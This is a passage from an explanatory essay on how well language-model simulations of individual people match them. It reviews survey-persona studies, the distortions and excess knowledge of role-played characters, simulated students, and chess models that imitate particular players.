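Without any information about the person, the model is 0.105 more accurate than random answers, and the full record adds another 0.014. The difference in accuracy between the full record and 14 demographic facts is small enough to be chance. The full record improves correlation more clearly, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. In an extreme case, the ratings of a lack of control, correlation rose fivefold while accuracy barely changed. The correlation is 0.080 even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is low, about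 as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Ahn and colleagues cite a separate study with a similar range, from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the persona.

The simulations were not much better at predicting group averages. The average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error expected from surveying about ten people.

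### Two readings of the Columbia results

One comparison in the same study is more favourable to the simulations. Peng and colleagues compared them with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost on some participants' survey records and answers, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. XGBoost needed about 180 participants' answers to match the simulation's correlation. The language model needed none, so unlike conventional models, it can give a rough idea of who leans which way on a question that nobody has yet answered.

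Described unfavourably, the simulation is barely more accurate with a full record of 500 answers than a generic persona is. XGBoost needed training data from only about 75 participants to match its accuracy. Nor is 180 participants a high standard, because these outcomes are hard to predict from this data by any method. Even when Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, and ridge regression also had limited success on the same records.

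Both descriptions are correct, and a short calculation shows why a simulation can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. Suppose its average prediction for a question is right. Let *r* be the item-level correlation, and let *s* be the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of people's answers, both measured as standard deviations. Then

average squared error ÷ variance of people's answers = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

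Predicting the average for everybody means *s* = 0, which gives a value of 1. A simulation beats this only if *s* is less than 2*r*. With randomness switched off, GPT-4.1's correlation in the Columbia data was 0.23, and Ahn and colleagues measured a typical spread of 0.63. These values give 1.11, an error 11 percent larger than from predicting the average. The simulated people differ from one another partly in the right directions, but by nearly three times as much as a correlation of 0.23 justifies.

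The error is smallest when *s* equals *r*. Pulling every prediction toward the average until the spread was 0.23 would lower the error to 0.95 without changing anyone's rank. This is only an illustration, since it uses typical values and squared errors, and the simulations' averages were also wrong. But it shows that the correlation is useful to someone who wants a ranking or can correct the predictions with some human data, and almost useless to someone who takes each simulated answer at face value.

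It also shows that adjusting the spread cannot solve the problem. If a simulated population varies as much as the real one, *s* = 1, and with a correlation of 0.23 its error would be 1.54. A simulation can match the variety of real people and also predict individuals accurately only when the correlation is high.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the simulations' errors into five types, the first of which they call insufficient individuation. Simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Simulations with full records were also closer to the generic model than to the people they represented, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise in people's answers accounts for part of the second difference. The low spread is still a real defect in a simulated population, but better information reduces it. In Park and colleagues'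 survey data, simulations given demographics had 70 percent of the human spread, and those given interviews and survey answers had 87 percent.

The second distortion is stereotyping, which the Scimex news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes as answering "as an average 'woman' rather than an individual woman". Simulations with full records differed from those with only demographics by 0.132, much less than they differed from the actual people. Some of this closeness is expected, because two runs of one model will share many errors. Park and colleagues found a more direct sign of stereotyping. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among participants but 0.57 among simulations with demographics, which means that simulated conservatives and liberals followed their party's line far more consistently than real ones do. Adding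 interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation to 0.38.

The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant may contribute to this. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after such training. Each model answered 59 survey questions about the economy as a member of a group, such as Democrats, Protestants or people with high incomes. The assistants made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among people, while the text predictors shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size. When asked instead to estimate how a group's answers divide among the options, the assistants were generally more accurate than the text predictors. A model can therefore describe a group's opinions reasonably well and still caricature them when it answers as a member. The models were fairly small and the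 test concerned groups, so the results apply only indirectly to simulations of individuals, though nearly all of those simulations use assistant models.

Peng and colleagues' third distortion, representation bias, means that simulations fit some people better than others. They were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Moderates probably give answers nearer the average, which are easier to match. In Park and colleagues' study, some groups also repeated their own answers more consistently when retested, with gaps of 3.5 percentage points between education groups and 3.9 between income groups. The best prompted simulation's accuracy varied less between these groups, by 2.7 and 2.6 points, so richer information can remove much of this bias.

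The fourth distortion is that the simulations share certain leanings regardless of whom they represent. They were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more comfortable with algorithmic hiring, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and rated ideas as less creative if they came from a human. Park and colleagues looked for a partisan lean on 92 survey questions and found almost none. Simulations given demographics leaned 0.03 standard deviations toward liberal answers, and those given interviews and survey answers leaned 0.01 toward conservative ones. The two findings are compatible because trust in algorithms and in strangers is not a left-right question, so a check for political bias alone would miss these shared leanings.

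The last is hyper-rationality. Besides answering factual questions almost perfectly, the simulations failed to reproduce some well-known irregularities in human choice. People tend to like an option more when a similar but worse one appears beside it, and they favour options in the middle of a range. The simulations showed neither effect. People also tend to stay with whatever option is already selected. The simulations showed this effect strongly in a famous published test, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the published result from its training text. If so, success on a classic experiment is little evidence that a simulation would behave like its subject in a new situation.

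Park and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by giving simulations richer data from interviews and survey answers. Across eight measures of distortion, this closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between real people and simulations based on demographics. Excessive rationality in the economic games was the only measure that did not improve at all.

### Household surveys and Facebook posts

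The Columbia results depend partly on how different the new studies were from the original survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested a much easier case. They built simulations from 38 demographic items and a random 728 of 911 questions in the German household panel, then predicted answers to the other 183. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best item-level correlation was 0.590, each from a different open model. With Qwen 3, adding personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia studies.

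Most of the held-out questions were about people's circumstances. About two thirds concerned migration and integration, housing, employment or income, and fewer than 4 percent concerned attitudes, values or personality. The panel also includes many refugees and other migrants, whose circumstances differ widely from those of people born in Germany. When a survey records someone's job, household and country of origin, it is unsurprising that a model can fill in related facts. This ability is useful to a company with gaps in its customer records, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation captures how someone thinks.

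Adding questions in random order worked as well as prioritizing those with widely varying answers, which the researchers had expected to be the most informative. The amount of information mattered more than the choice of questions. Having the model reason before answering improved the ranking of people but not the accuracy of individual answers.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* describes a harder test with a Dutch household panel, in which simulations had to predict answers that people gave in 2023 or later from their earlier answers to different questionnaires. On the panel's regular yearly questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers exactly with no personal information. With background facts, three models scored between 48.6 and 51.5 percent, and the best version, which also had a profile and relevant earlier answers, reached 53.6 percent.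 Personal information brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one, because without it, the model tends to repeat one popular answer. But when the researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers, the simulated answers produced almost entirely different groups from the real ones, so a company that used them to divide up its customers would get the wrong groups.

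The Facebook test by Di Cursi and colleagues used even less suitable information, an average of 867 words of posts from each of 125 people. For openness to experience, GPT-4 with posts had an average error of 0.50 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the population's scores. But random draws are easy to beat, since they add needless variation to every guess, and Gemma and Llama had a slightly lower error of 0.47 with no posts at all. The researchers then gave the models each person's actual trait scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism, so the weaker models would have failed even with perfect information about each person's personality. Park and colleagues got better results on personality with far more text about each person and a much newer model.

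### Which questions and which people

Simulations do best on questions about a person's circumstances and on settled attitudes related to the information they are given. In the Dutch panel, the simulated distributions were closest to the human ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest off for leisure, personality and social integration, where answers depend on personal experience or on how people see themselves. The simulations also did better on questions with two options than on questions with many.

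In the Dutch data, the strongest predictor of a correct answer was how much people's answers varied. Simulations did best where nearly everyone agreed, but any method that predicts typical answers would too.

Peng and colleagues found that item-level correlation, which typical answers can't inflate, was highest for cognitive tasks, personality, conflict, concern for others and people's dealings with technology. It was lower for politics, and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than another, on which the simulations seemed to prefer the acceptable answer. The politics finding appears to contradict the Dutch results and those of Ahn and colleagues, who found that simulations recovered views on policies better than anything else. But the Dutch result concerns the distribution of answers, not who gave which answer, and the Columbia studies also asked about less familiar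 matters, such as how favourably people view someone who donates to both political parties. Knowing that a person is conservative helps much less in predicting their answer to that question than to one about taxes.

Simulations match people worst on choices with real consequences. The clearest test so far is the economic games, in which giving a simulation a detailed interview with the person helped no more than giving it their age, gender, race and politics.

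The simulations' accuracy varies fairly little between broad demographic groups. On the General Social Survey, it differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between men and women. For simulations given interviews and survey answers, it differed by 5.2 points between political groups, the same as the difference in how consistent those groups' own answers were. Richer information widened one gap, between people who attend religious services more often and those who attend less often, from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

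Accuracy depends far more on how unusual a person's answers are. The Dutch simulations were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. In the Facebook test, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people who scored highest, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. Most people in that sample were very open, so a model that described everyone as open was right about most of them. For the least open quarter, random draws from the population would have been more accurate than GPT-4.

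## What a simulated person knows that the real one does not, and the reverse

A base model's training text covers far more facts than any one person knows, so a simulation of someone can correctly answer questions that the real person could not. The text also leaves out much of what people know best, such as how their own workplace runs or which of their unpublished experiments failed, so the simulation can make up answers to questions that the person could have answered easily.

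### Correct answers the person would not give

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) introduced the term "hyper-accuracy distortion" for simulated people knowing things that real people would not. When simulated participants estimated obscure quantities, most of those run on ChatGPT and other then-new GPT models gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees centigrade. Older GPT models did not seem to show this distortion, so the training that makes models more truthful may be the cause.

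A simulation can know much more than the real person even when its prompt includes detailed information about them. Peng and colleagues tested simulations whose prompts contained people's Twin-2K-500 survey records, which include tests of cognitive ability and therefore many of each person's own mistakes. The test covered 19 fees that American companies charge, such as the "concession recovery fee" on a rental car. Each of 400 participants saw six fees and picked the best of four definitions for each. People were right 51.75 percent of the time and their simulations 99.88 percent, which is about three mistakes in 2,400 answers. People's scores varied widely, while nearly every simulation got full marks, so the simulations' scores gave almost no indication of which people understood the fees.

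The same participants rated how fair the fees were on a seven-point scale, and the averages were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for simulations. But the survey had shown people the correct definition after each answer, so they knew what a fee was for when they judged its fairness. The study therefore can't show whether the simulations' extra knowledge would make their opinions differ from those of people who were still mistaken.

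Another of the studies asked people and their simulations how TikTok and Netflix choose what to recommend. On TikTok, 90.2 percent of people and 99.6 percent of simulations selected the answer that the platform analyses past activity, and the Netflix figures were similar. The gap was much wider on questions about what people do with this knowledge. About 54 percent of Netflix users said they rate programmes to influence later recommendations, compared with 99.5 percent of their simulations. Many people know how a system works but don't act on that knowledge, and the simulations almost completely failed to reproduce this.

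### Agreement on errors

Hyper-accuracy limits a simulation's fidelity. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 questions right and the simulation gets 95 right, and count the two as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 percent of the questions and both wrong on 0.40 × 0.05 = 2 percent, so they will agree on 59 percent by chance. Agreement can reach at most 65 percent, which happens when all five of the simulation's mistakes fall on questions the person also missed.

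| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated mistakes | Best possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 3 | 0 |
| Only the simulation right | 38 | 35 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |
| **Agreement** | **59** | **65** |

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

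It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. In this example it cannot exceed (0.65 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 0.15, however much the builder tells the model about the person. For the fee definitions, with all the answers pooled, the limit is about 0.003.

Raw agreement can favour the wrong simulation. A simulation that never makes a mistake agrees with this person on 60 questions, although its kappa is zero. One that gets 60 right, like the person, but makes its mistakes on unrelated questions agrees on only 52. A builder who selected for raw agreement would therefore choose the first. Telling a model to make more mistakes doesn't solve the problem unless the mistakes fall on the questions the person gets wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a strict test would also check whether the simulation and the person chose the same wrong option.

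### Simulated students and exam-takers

Exam developers want realistic mistakes because they need to know how hard a new question is before they use it. They normally find out by trying it on hundreds of students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models could replace that step, using questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, the American college admission test. The difficulty of every question was already known from real test-takers. The models rated each question's difficulty with the correct answer in view. They also took the tests, with and without an instruction to act as a weak, average or strong student.

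Instructing a model to answer as a student usually changed its score by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 93.9 percent on the medical questions when told to answer as a weak student, compared with 94.6 percent without the instruction. GPT-4o's score rose with the instruction. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4 percent were answered correctly by at least nine in ten models.

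The difficulty ratings were not much better. Their rank correlation with real difficulty, which measures only whether the questions are in the right order, averaged 0.28 across tests and 0.13 on the medical exam. Most ratings were also too low. Averaging a model's ratings across all the student roles helped somewhat, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out. Their prompts were short and contained no examples of real students' mistakes, so the results are evidence only against simulating students with a bare label such as "weak student".

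Language models that simulate examinees are often better at ranking questions by difficulty than at estimating how difficult each one is. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the old GPT-3.5 ranked questions very well, with a correlation of 0.87, but its difficulty estimates had a typical error of 1.90, when the questions ranged only from −2 to 2. The paper also cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. A developer could use such estimates to arrange questions from easy to hard, but a test built from them to a target pass rate would be too difficult.

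Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who has learned only part of a subject. A model cannot "unknow" a method, so its mistakes tend to be superficial departures from an expert's solution. The paper reports no experiments, but it sets out useful requirements for a realistic mistake. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one writes 52 − 17 = 45. A faithful simulation of that pupil should answer 43 to 83 − 46, describe the faulty rule when explaining its answer, and still get 58 − 23 right, because the rule gives the correct answer there. Random wrong answers could match the pupil's score but would fail all three checks.

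Yuan and colleagues want developers to say in advance what a simulated learner knows, where its errors come from and whether it can learn. Zhou and colleagues show how much even a basic version of this can help. They used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school pupils had taken, and broke the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. They gave each simulated pupil a prompt listing the skills it had and the skills it lacked.

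Without these profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different sets of answers for 536 simulated pupils, and nearly two thirds of those pupils had a perfect score. With the profiles it produced 133 different sets, compared with 267 among the real pupils. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86. The correlation reached 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched the real population, and the typical error in the difficulty estimates fell from 6.31 to 0.90.

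Two of the eight model configurations were too weak to play a good student, not too knowledgeable. Mistral Small scored about four points lower (out of 15) than real pupils with the same skills. Qwen 3.5 27B performed only like an average pupil, even when the prompt gave it every skill. A profile therefore can't supply ability that a model lacks, although it can restrain a capable model.

These gains are impressive, but they come from a single well-known test on a topic that divides neatly into skills. A profile also describes a type of pupil. Five skills give 32 types, and all pupils of one type get the same description, whatever their individual habits. *StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to simulating a specific person because it trains each simulator on a real learner's data and scores it on other records from that learner.

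### Limits of date and biography

Historical figures are a convenient check on excess knowledge, because nobody can know about events after their own death. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had four models play 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about US presidents. On questions about later presidents, Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 percent, and the other two models less than 3 percent. Some refusals still gave an answer. A simulated Marie Curie, asked for the 46th president, replied "I don't know. Let me ask my husband" and then reported that he had named Joe Biden.

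The prompt told the models to output only the answer, which probably discouraged refusals, and Bai and colleagues accept that some users may want a character who can discuss the present. It is more worrying that refusals increased gradually around the year of death instead of starting there, so the models were not applying a definite cut-off. Playing a role also made three of the four models less accurate. Llama answered every question correctly as itself, but only 92 percent of those it attempted in character. Accuracy also fell when the models played living public figures, so the decline wasn't a side effect of playing someone who had died.

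Newer models handle dates much better but still fail on other limits to what a character would know. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters, checking separately whether they recognised a limit and whether they respected it. For instance, a model playing Shakespeare is asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, it is asked a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess, and the correct answer is "I cannot answer that question".

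The researchers counted how often a model answered a question after indicating that the character would not know about its subject. When the question was about modern concepts such as smartphones, GPT-5.5 did this in 4.5 percent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6.8 percent. When it was about specific people and characters from outside the role's world, the figures were 87.8 and 55.6 percent. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is absurd when addressed to Shakespeare, but a question about Beth Harmon's teacher looks like ordinary trivia, and the model can easily stop answering as the character.

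Asking GPT-4o whether the character knew the person, before asking the factual question in the same conversation, raised correct refusals from 10.4 to 80.6 percent. Han and colleagues warn that the model may simply be staying consistent with its earlier "no", though that may be good enough for someone who only needs the refusal.

A simulated person can convincingly deny knowing something that the model still knows. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical figures, including a Darwin who denies all knowledge of DNA. It used probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity. Prompting changed what the models wrote but hardly changed how they represented truth internally. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character moved false beliefs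 from the person's era, such as the existence of an aether that carries light, only 0.05 of the way from false to true. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", that model stood by such a belief 14 percent of the time. More intensive character training raised this to 62 percent, though the internal shift was still small, at 0.124. The probes may be measuring something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, but the behaviour under challenge supports the same conclusion.

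The prompt can also give a simulation knowledge that the real person lacks. For example, a folder of company emails used to simulate an employee may include messages the employee never saw. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested a similar situation with 480 invented scenes. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics saying in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a companion asks the character what they said. Each scene had a second version with a different object and place, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

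Across 11 open models, characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at 72 points above. Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely made the mistake, including GPT-6 Sol (no more than 1 point above guessing) and Claude Opus 5.5 (no more than 5.4). The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 26 points above guessing in the language test, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer. Avoiding the mistake sometimes depended on incidental formatting, and rearranging the same kind of information raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points.

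Zhang's most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe. *Staying In Character* (2026) applies the same idea to characters from eight novels, limiting each character's memory to what they could have learned by a given point in the story. Its test has 2,442 questions the characters should be able to answer and 1,944 they should decline. Both kinds are necessary because a simulation that declined every question would handle the second kind correctly but be useless.

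Filtering the prompt can't remove what the model learned in training. *TimeCapsule* (2026) avoids that problem with a model trained only on text up to 1875, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) had people converse with one limited to text up to 1930. Such a model can't mention DNA when it plays Darwin, because DNA's role in heredity appears nowhere in its training text. But the cutoff restricts the model to a period rather than to one person's knowledge, so it can still draw on thousands of books that Darwin never opened. Using this method for a living person would require knowing everything that person has read.

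### Facts that only the person has

Historical tests reveal excess knowledge, but they can't show whether a simulation invents private facts, because the person can't correct it. The Columbia studies could compare simulations with the participants' own answers. In the study of online platforms, 35.5 percent of the TikTok group said they used TikTok a few hours every month and 33.8 percent a few hours every week, while just over half of the group's simulations answered "Never". In another study, 53.8 percent of people said they owned luxury products, compared with 25.8 percent of their simulations.

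A third study asked people how much they and the organisation they worked for rely on numbers and on intuition. Simulated and real scores correlated at about 0.5 for the person and between 0.20 and 0.25 for the organisation. Peng and colleagues explain that the survey record contains a lot about the participants and little about their employers. The simulation answered both sets of questions anyway, and its answers about the organisation were still partly informed, since someone's occupation and outlook offer some clue to where they work.

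More data would fix some of these errors. One more question would have settled whether the person uses TikTok. The problem is harder with an expert, whose private knowledge includes unpublished results, confidential cases and changes of mind since their last book. The simulation's builder can't list these in advance. Kassis could catch wrong answers because he asked about positions the experts had taken in public. There is no public record of unpublished work to check against, so only the expert could catch a made-up answer about it.

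### A better adviser and a worse likeness

A simulation's excess knowledge is an advantage for some purposes. A customer who wants to know what a concession recovery fee is should ask the simulation rather than the person it represents, who has about an even chance of being wrong. But a regulator deciding whether companies explain their fees clearly enough needs to survey real people, because practically all the simulations would understand the fees and the regulator would conclude that the explanations needed no improvement.

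A simulated expert may answer questions that the real expert would decline. Suppose someone asks a simulated heart specialist about a skin condition. The real specialist might say "I don't know, ask a dermatologist", while the simulation answers from the base model's general medical knowledge. That answer may well be correct and more useful than a refusal, but it doesn't draw on the specialist's own knowledge, and the user could have got it from the base model without simulating the specialist. The user also doesn't learn that the specialist would not have felt qualified to answer.

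If a builder makes the simulation decline questions the real person could not answer, it becomes a better likeness but a less helpful adviser. This trade-off disappears when the real person has private knowledge that the simulation lacks. For example, if a specialist has just seen a drug fail in an unpublished trial and the simulation recommends it based on older papers, the recommendation is wrong and also differs from what the specialist would say.

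## Chess as a test of style and strength

A simulated specialist is hard to check when only the real specialist can judge the answers. Chess largely avoids this problem because a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human, can estimate how much each move reduces a player's chances of winning. Active online players leave thousands of recorded games, each with dozens of decisions, and nearly every position after the opening is new. Researchers can therefore test a simulated player on far more decisions than any survey contains, and they can measure its fidelity to the real player separately from its ability.

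For fidelity they use move match, the share of positions in held-out games where the model's top choice is the move the person played. For ability they let the model play whole games and compute an Elo rating from the results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the Elo formula predicts

expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76 points in 100 games.

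The two measures can differ widely because move match counts every mismatch equally. A model that plays 39 of Magnus Carlsen's 40 moves and gives away its queen on the other has a move match of 97.5 percent and has probably lost the game. An engine plays better than Carlsen but often chooses different moves, which lowers its move match.

Most of the systems below are small neural networks trained only on chess games. They provide direct evidence about imitating a person's decisions, but only indirect evidence about a general language model playing a named expert.

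### From thousands of games to twenty

The open-source network Maia learned from millions of online games to predict the moves of a typical player at a given rating. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained it further on the games of 400 amateurs, making a separate model for each. Every amateur had played at least 20,000 games. The personal models predicted their players' moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best general Maia for each player, although the researchers had doubted that individuals differ enough for personal training to help much.

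The gain from personal training depended on having many games. Training raised move match from 52.8 to 58.0 percent for players with 40,000 games, and from 53.2 to 55.0 percent for players with 5,000. For players with 1,000 games, it lowered move match from 52.7 to 49.7 percent, probably because the model fitted accidental patterns in the small sample.

The personal models were better at predicting moves of every quality, including serious mistakes. This is what a coach would need from a simulated club player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also ran all 400 models on 100 games by a player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. That model belonged to the right player 98.3 percent of the time, or 98.9 percent when they used only the player's blunders.

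The right model predicts only about five more moves in every hundred than a wrong one, but it can identify a player this accurately because small differences add up over many moves. Suppose 100 games contain 4,000 moves, and the right model predicts 55 percent of them while a wrong one predicts 50 percent. The right model gets 2,200 correct and the wrong one 2,000, while chance would typically shift each total by only about 32. A model can therefore identify a player almost perfectly and still be wrong about nearly half of that player's moves.

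McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built a separate network that identifies players but cannot choose moves. It converts each game into a list of numbers and averages the lists from 100 games by each player. It then matches an unknown player to the known player with the closest average. It picked the right player from 2,844 candidates 98 percent of the time. But a crude comparison of the first five moves was right 93 percent of the time, because amateurs tend to repeat openings they have memorised. Without the first 15 moves of each game, the network was still right 86 percent of the time, while the crude method was right only 24 percent of the time.

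Strong players were much harder to tell apart. The network, which had trained on amateurs, identified only 31 percent of high-ranking players from a pool of 2,157. That is far above chance, but it suggests that individual style is harder to detect in the players people are most likely to want simulated. Early attempts at personal Maia models of grandmasters also gained less than the amateur models did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that the best players usually choose a move close to the best one, which leaves a human-like model less room to improve on an engine's predictions.

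Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed to about 20. Their system, Maia4All, first learns the habits of many players with long records. For a new player, it finds the known players with the most similar habits, blends their profiles, and adjusts the blend to fit the new player's games. Twenty games raised move match from 51.4 to 53.2 percent, and 500 games raised it to 53.7. A perfect score is impossible because, as Tang and colleagues point out, people don't always play the same move in the same position.

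### What a champion's name adds

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) tested whether a model can imitate a famous player when the prompt gives only the player's name. CHSM8 is a chess network that also reads a written instruction about how to play. Badanin trained it first on 1.07 billion online games, then on games paired with descriptions of their style and games by top players paired with instructions such as "play like Magnus Carlsen". The model scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

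The test used up to 30 held-out games by each of 99 players from the official world top 100, about 124,000 moves in total. For each game, Badanin compared the right name with another top player's name, as a control, and with no name.

| Prediction | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Random legal move | 5.8% |
| CHSM8, no name | 54.7% |
| CHSM8, another top player's name | 55.0% |
| CHSM8, the right name | 56.2% |
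| Related model with extra training on strong players' games, no names | 55.8% |

Giving the model a player's right name instead of a wrong one raised move match by 1.2 percentage points. The players made about 45 moves per game, so that is about one extra correct prediction every two games. The effect is small but real, since the uncertainty in each figure is about 0.2 points. The right name improved move match for 88 of the 99 players. It gave a better fit for 94 of them on a measure that also counts the probability the model gave to moves other than its top choice.

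A larger test of the final version of CHSM8 gave a similar result. Badanin used about 1,000 held-out games for each of 20 players and scored every game with the right name and with a wrong one. The right name raised the average probability the model gave to the move actually played from 47.1 to 48.7 percent, and the probability rose for all 20 players.

CHSM8 therefore captures something about how these people play. But its simulated Carlsen resembles him much less than matching more than half of his moves would suggest, because the model matches almost as many without being given a name. Strong players mostly make moves that any good chess model would predict. The last row of the table shows the problem even more clearly. More training on strong players' games, with no information about who was playing, raised the move match nearly as much as giving the model the right name.

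### A simulated Carlsen with a rating of 1903

Badanin also fine-tuned a separate model on the games of each of 14 players, starting from the related model in the last row of the table, which had a rating of 1890. Each fine-tuned model then played 1,000 games against a strength-limited version of Stockfish, a leading engine.

| Player | Training games | Move match before | Move match after | Rating after |
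|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 17,561 | 55.4% | 56.9% | 1903 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 19,997 | 54.0% | 57.2% | 1850 |
| Vincent Keymer | 10,906 | 53.8% | 56.7% | 1887 |
| Anatoly Karpov | 3,128 | 51.9% | 54.3% | 1905 |
| Alireza Firouzja | 19,999 | 55.5% | 55.9% | 1884 |
| Bobby Fischer | 660 | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1875 |

Training on Carlsen's games made the model slightly more like Carlsen but not measurably stronger. Its rating rose by 13 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about 19 points in each rating. Badanin says the fine-tunes "mostly failed" even at imitating their players, since seven of the 14 gained less than one point of move match. Badanin blames the shortage of games by any one person, but the amount of data doesn't explain everything, because Firouzja's model had the most positions and gained only 0.4 points.

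The simulated Carlsen's rating of 1903 is not comparable with Carlsen's official rating of 2823. FIDE, the international chess federation, computes official ratings from games between people in registered events. Badanin calculated each model's rating from its score against one opponent, the chess engine Stockfish, set to a nominal strength of 2000. At that setting, Stockfish mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes. The simulated Carlsen scored about 36 percent against it, which corresponds to a rating of 1903.

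The result also depends on the choice of opponent. The base model for the fine-tunes has a lower rating than a rival called Otter, 1890 against 2021, yet it scored 56 percent against Otter. Badanin then recalculated the ratings from all 64,746 games between 20 systems, keeping Stockfish fixed at 2000. The simulated Carlsen rose to 2022 and its base model to 2006. The ratings are still good enough to compare these two models, and the difference between them is negligible on both scales.

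The most likely reason for the missing strength is that the model learned which moves Carlsen chose but not the calculation behind them. Good evidence for this comes from *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), which predicts human moves by combining Maia-3, a newer version of Maia, with an engine's analysis of 16 plausible moves. For players with online blitz ratings above 3000, the engine's analysis raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Telling the model which player was moving added only another 0.2 percentage points. To predict these players better, Maia-3 mostly needed the ability to look ahead, and very little information about the individual player.

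In Badanin's tests, a version of Maia-3 without the Stockfish engine had a rating of 2271, while Matilda, which uses Stockfish, reached 3009. So attaching an engine can make a simulated champion play extremely well. But the added strength comes from Stockfish, and a user who only wants strong moves could run Stockfish without the simulation.

Carlson also found that, before filtering, between 76 and 98 percent of the supposedly human data for ratings above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A model trained on the unfiltered games would mostly imitate engines, and testing it on the same kind of data would not reveal the error.

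Of the 14 models, Nakamura's had the largest gain in move match, 3.2 points, and the largest loss of strength, 40 rating points, although the real Nakamura is second in the world. Badanin concludes that fitting a particular style more closely makes a model weaker against an engine. A plausible explanation is that some of Nakamura's moves work only because he has calculated what comes next, so a model that plays them without calculating gets into trouble.

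The other players' results give little support to a general rule. Keymer's model gained almost as much move match as Nakamura's and lost only 3 rating points. Karpov's model gained 2.4 points of move match, and its rating rose by 15. Nakamura's model also had an advantage in imitating its player, because Badanin had chosen the training method by testing it on Nakamura's games.

Training a weaker model on a champion's games can make it stronger. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network separately on the games of each of ten grandmasters, and all ten versions played better than the original. The original had learned from online players of all strengths, so grandmaster games could probably still improve its general play, whereas Badanin's network had already trained on players rated 2200 or more. Frisoni and colleagues also counted any illegal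 move as a loss, so some of the improvement may have come from making fewer illegal moves. Even the improved models, named after grandmasters with an average rating of 2817, scored only about 60 percent against Stockfish on its lowest skill setting.

### Asking for strong or weak play

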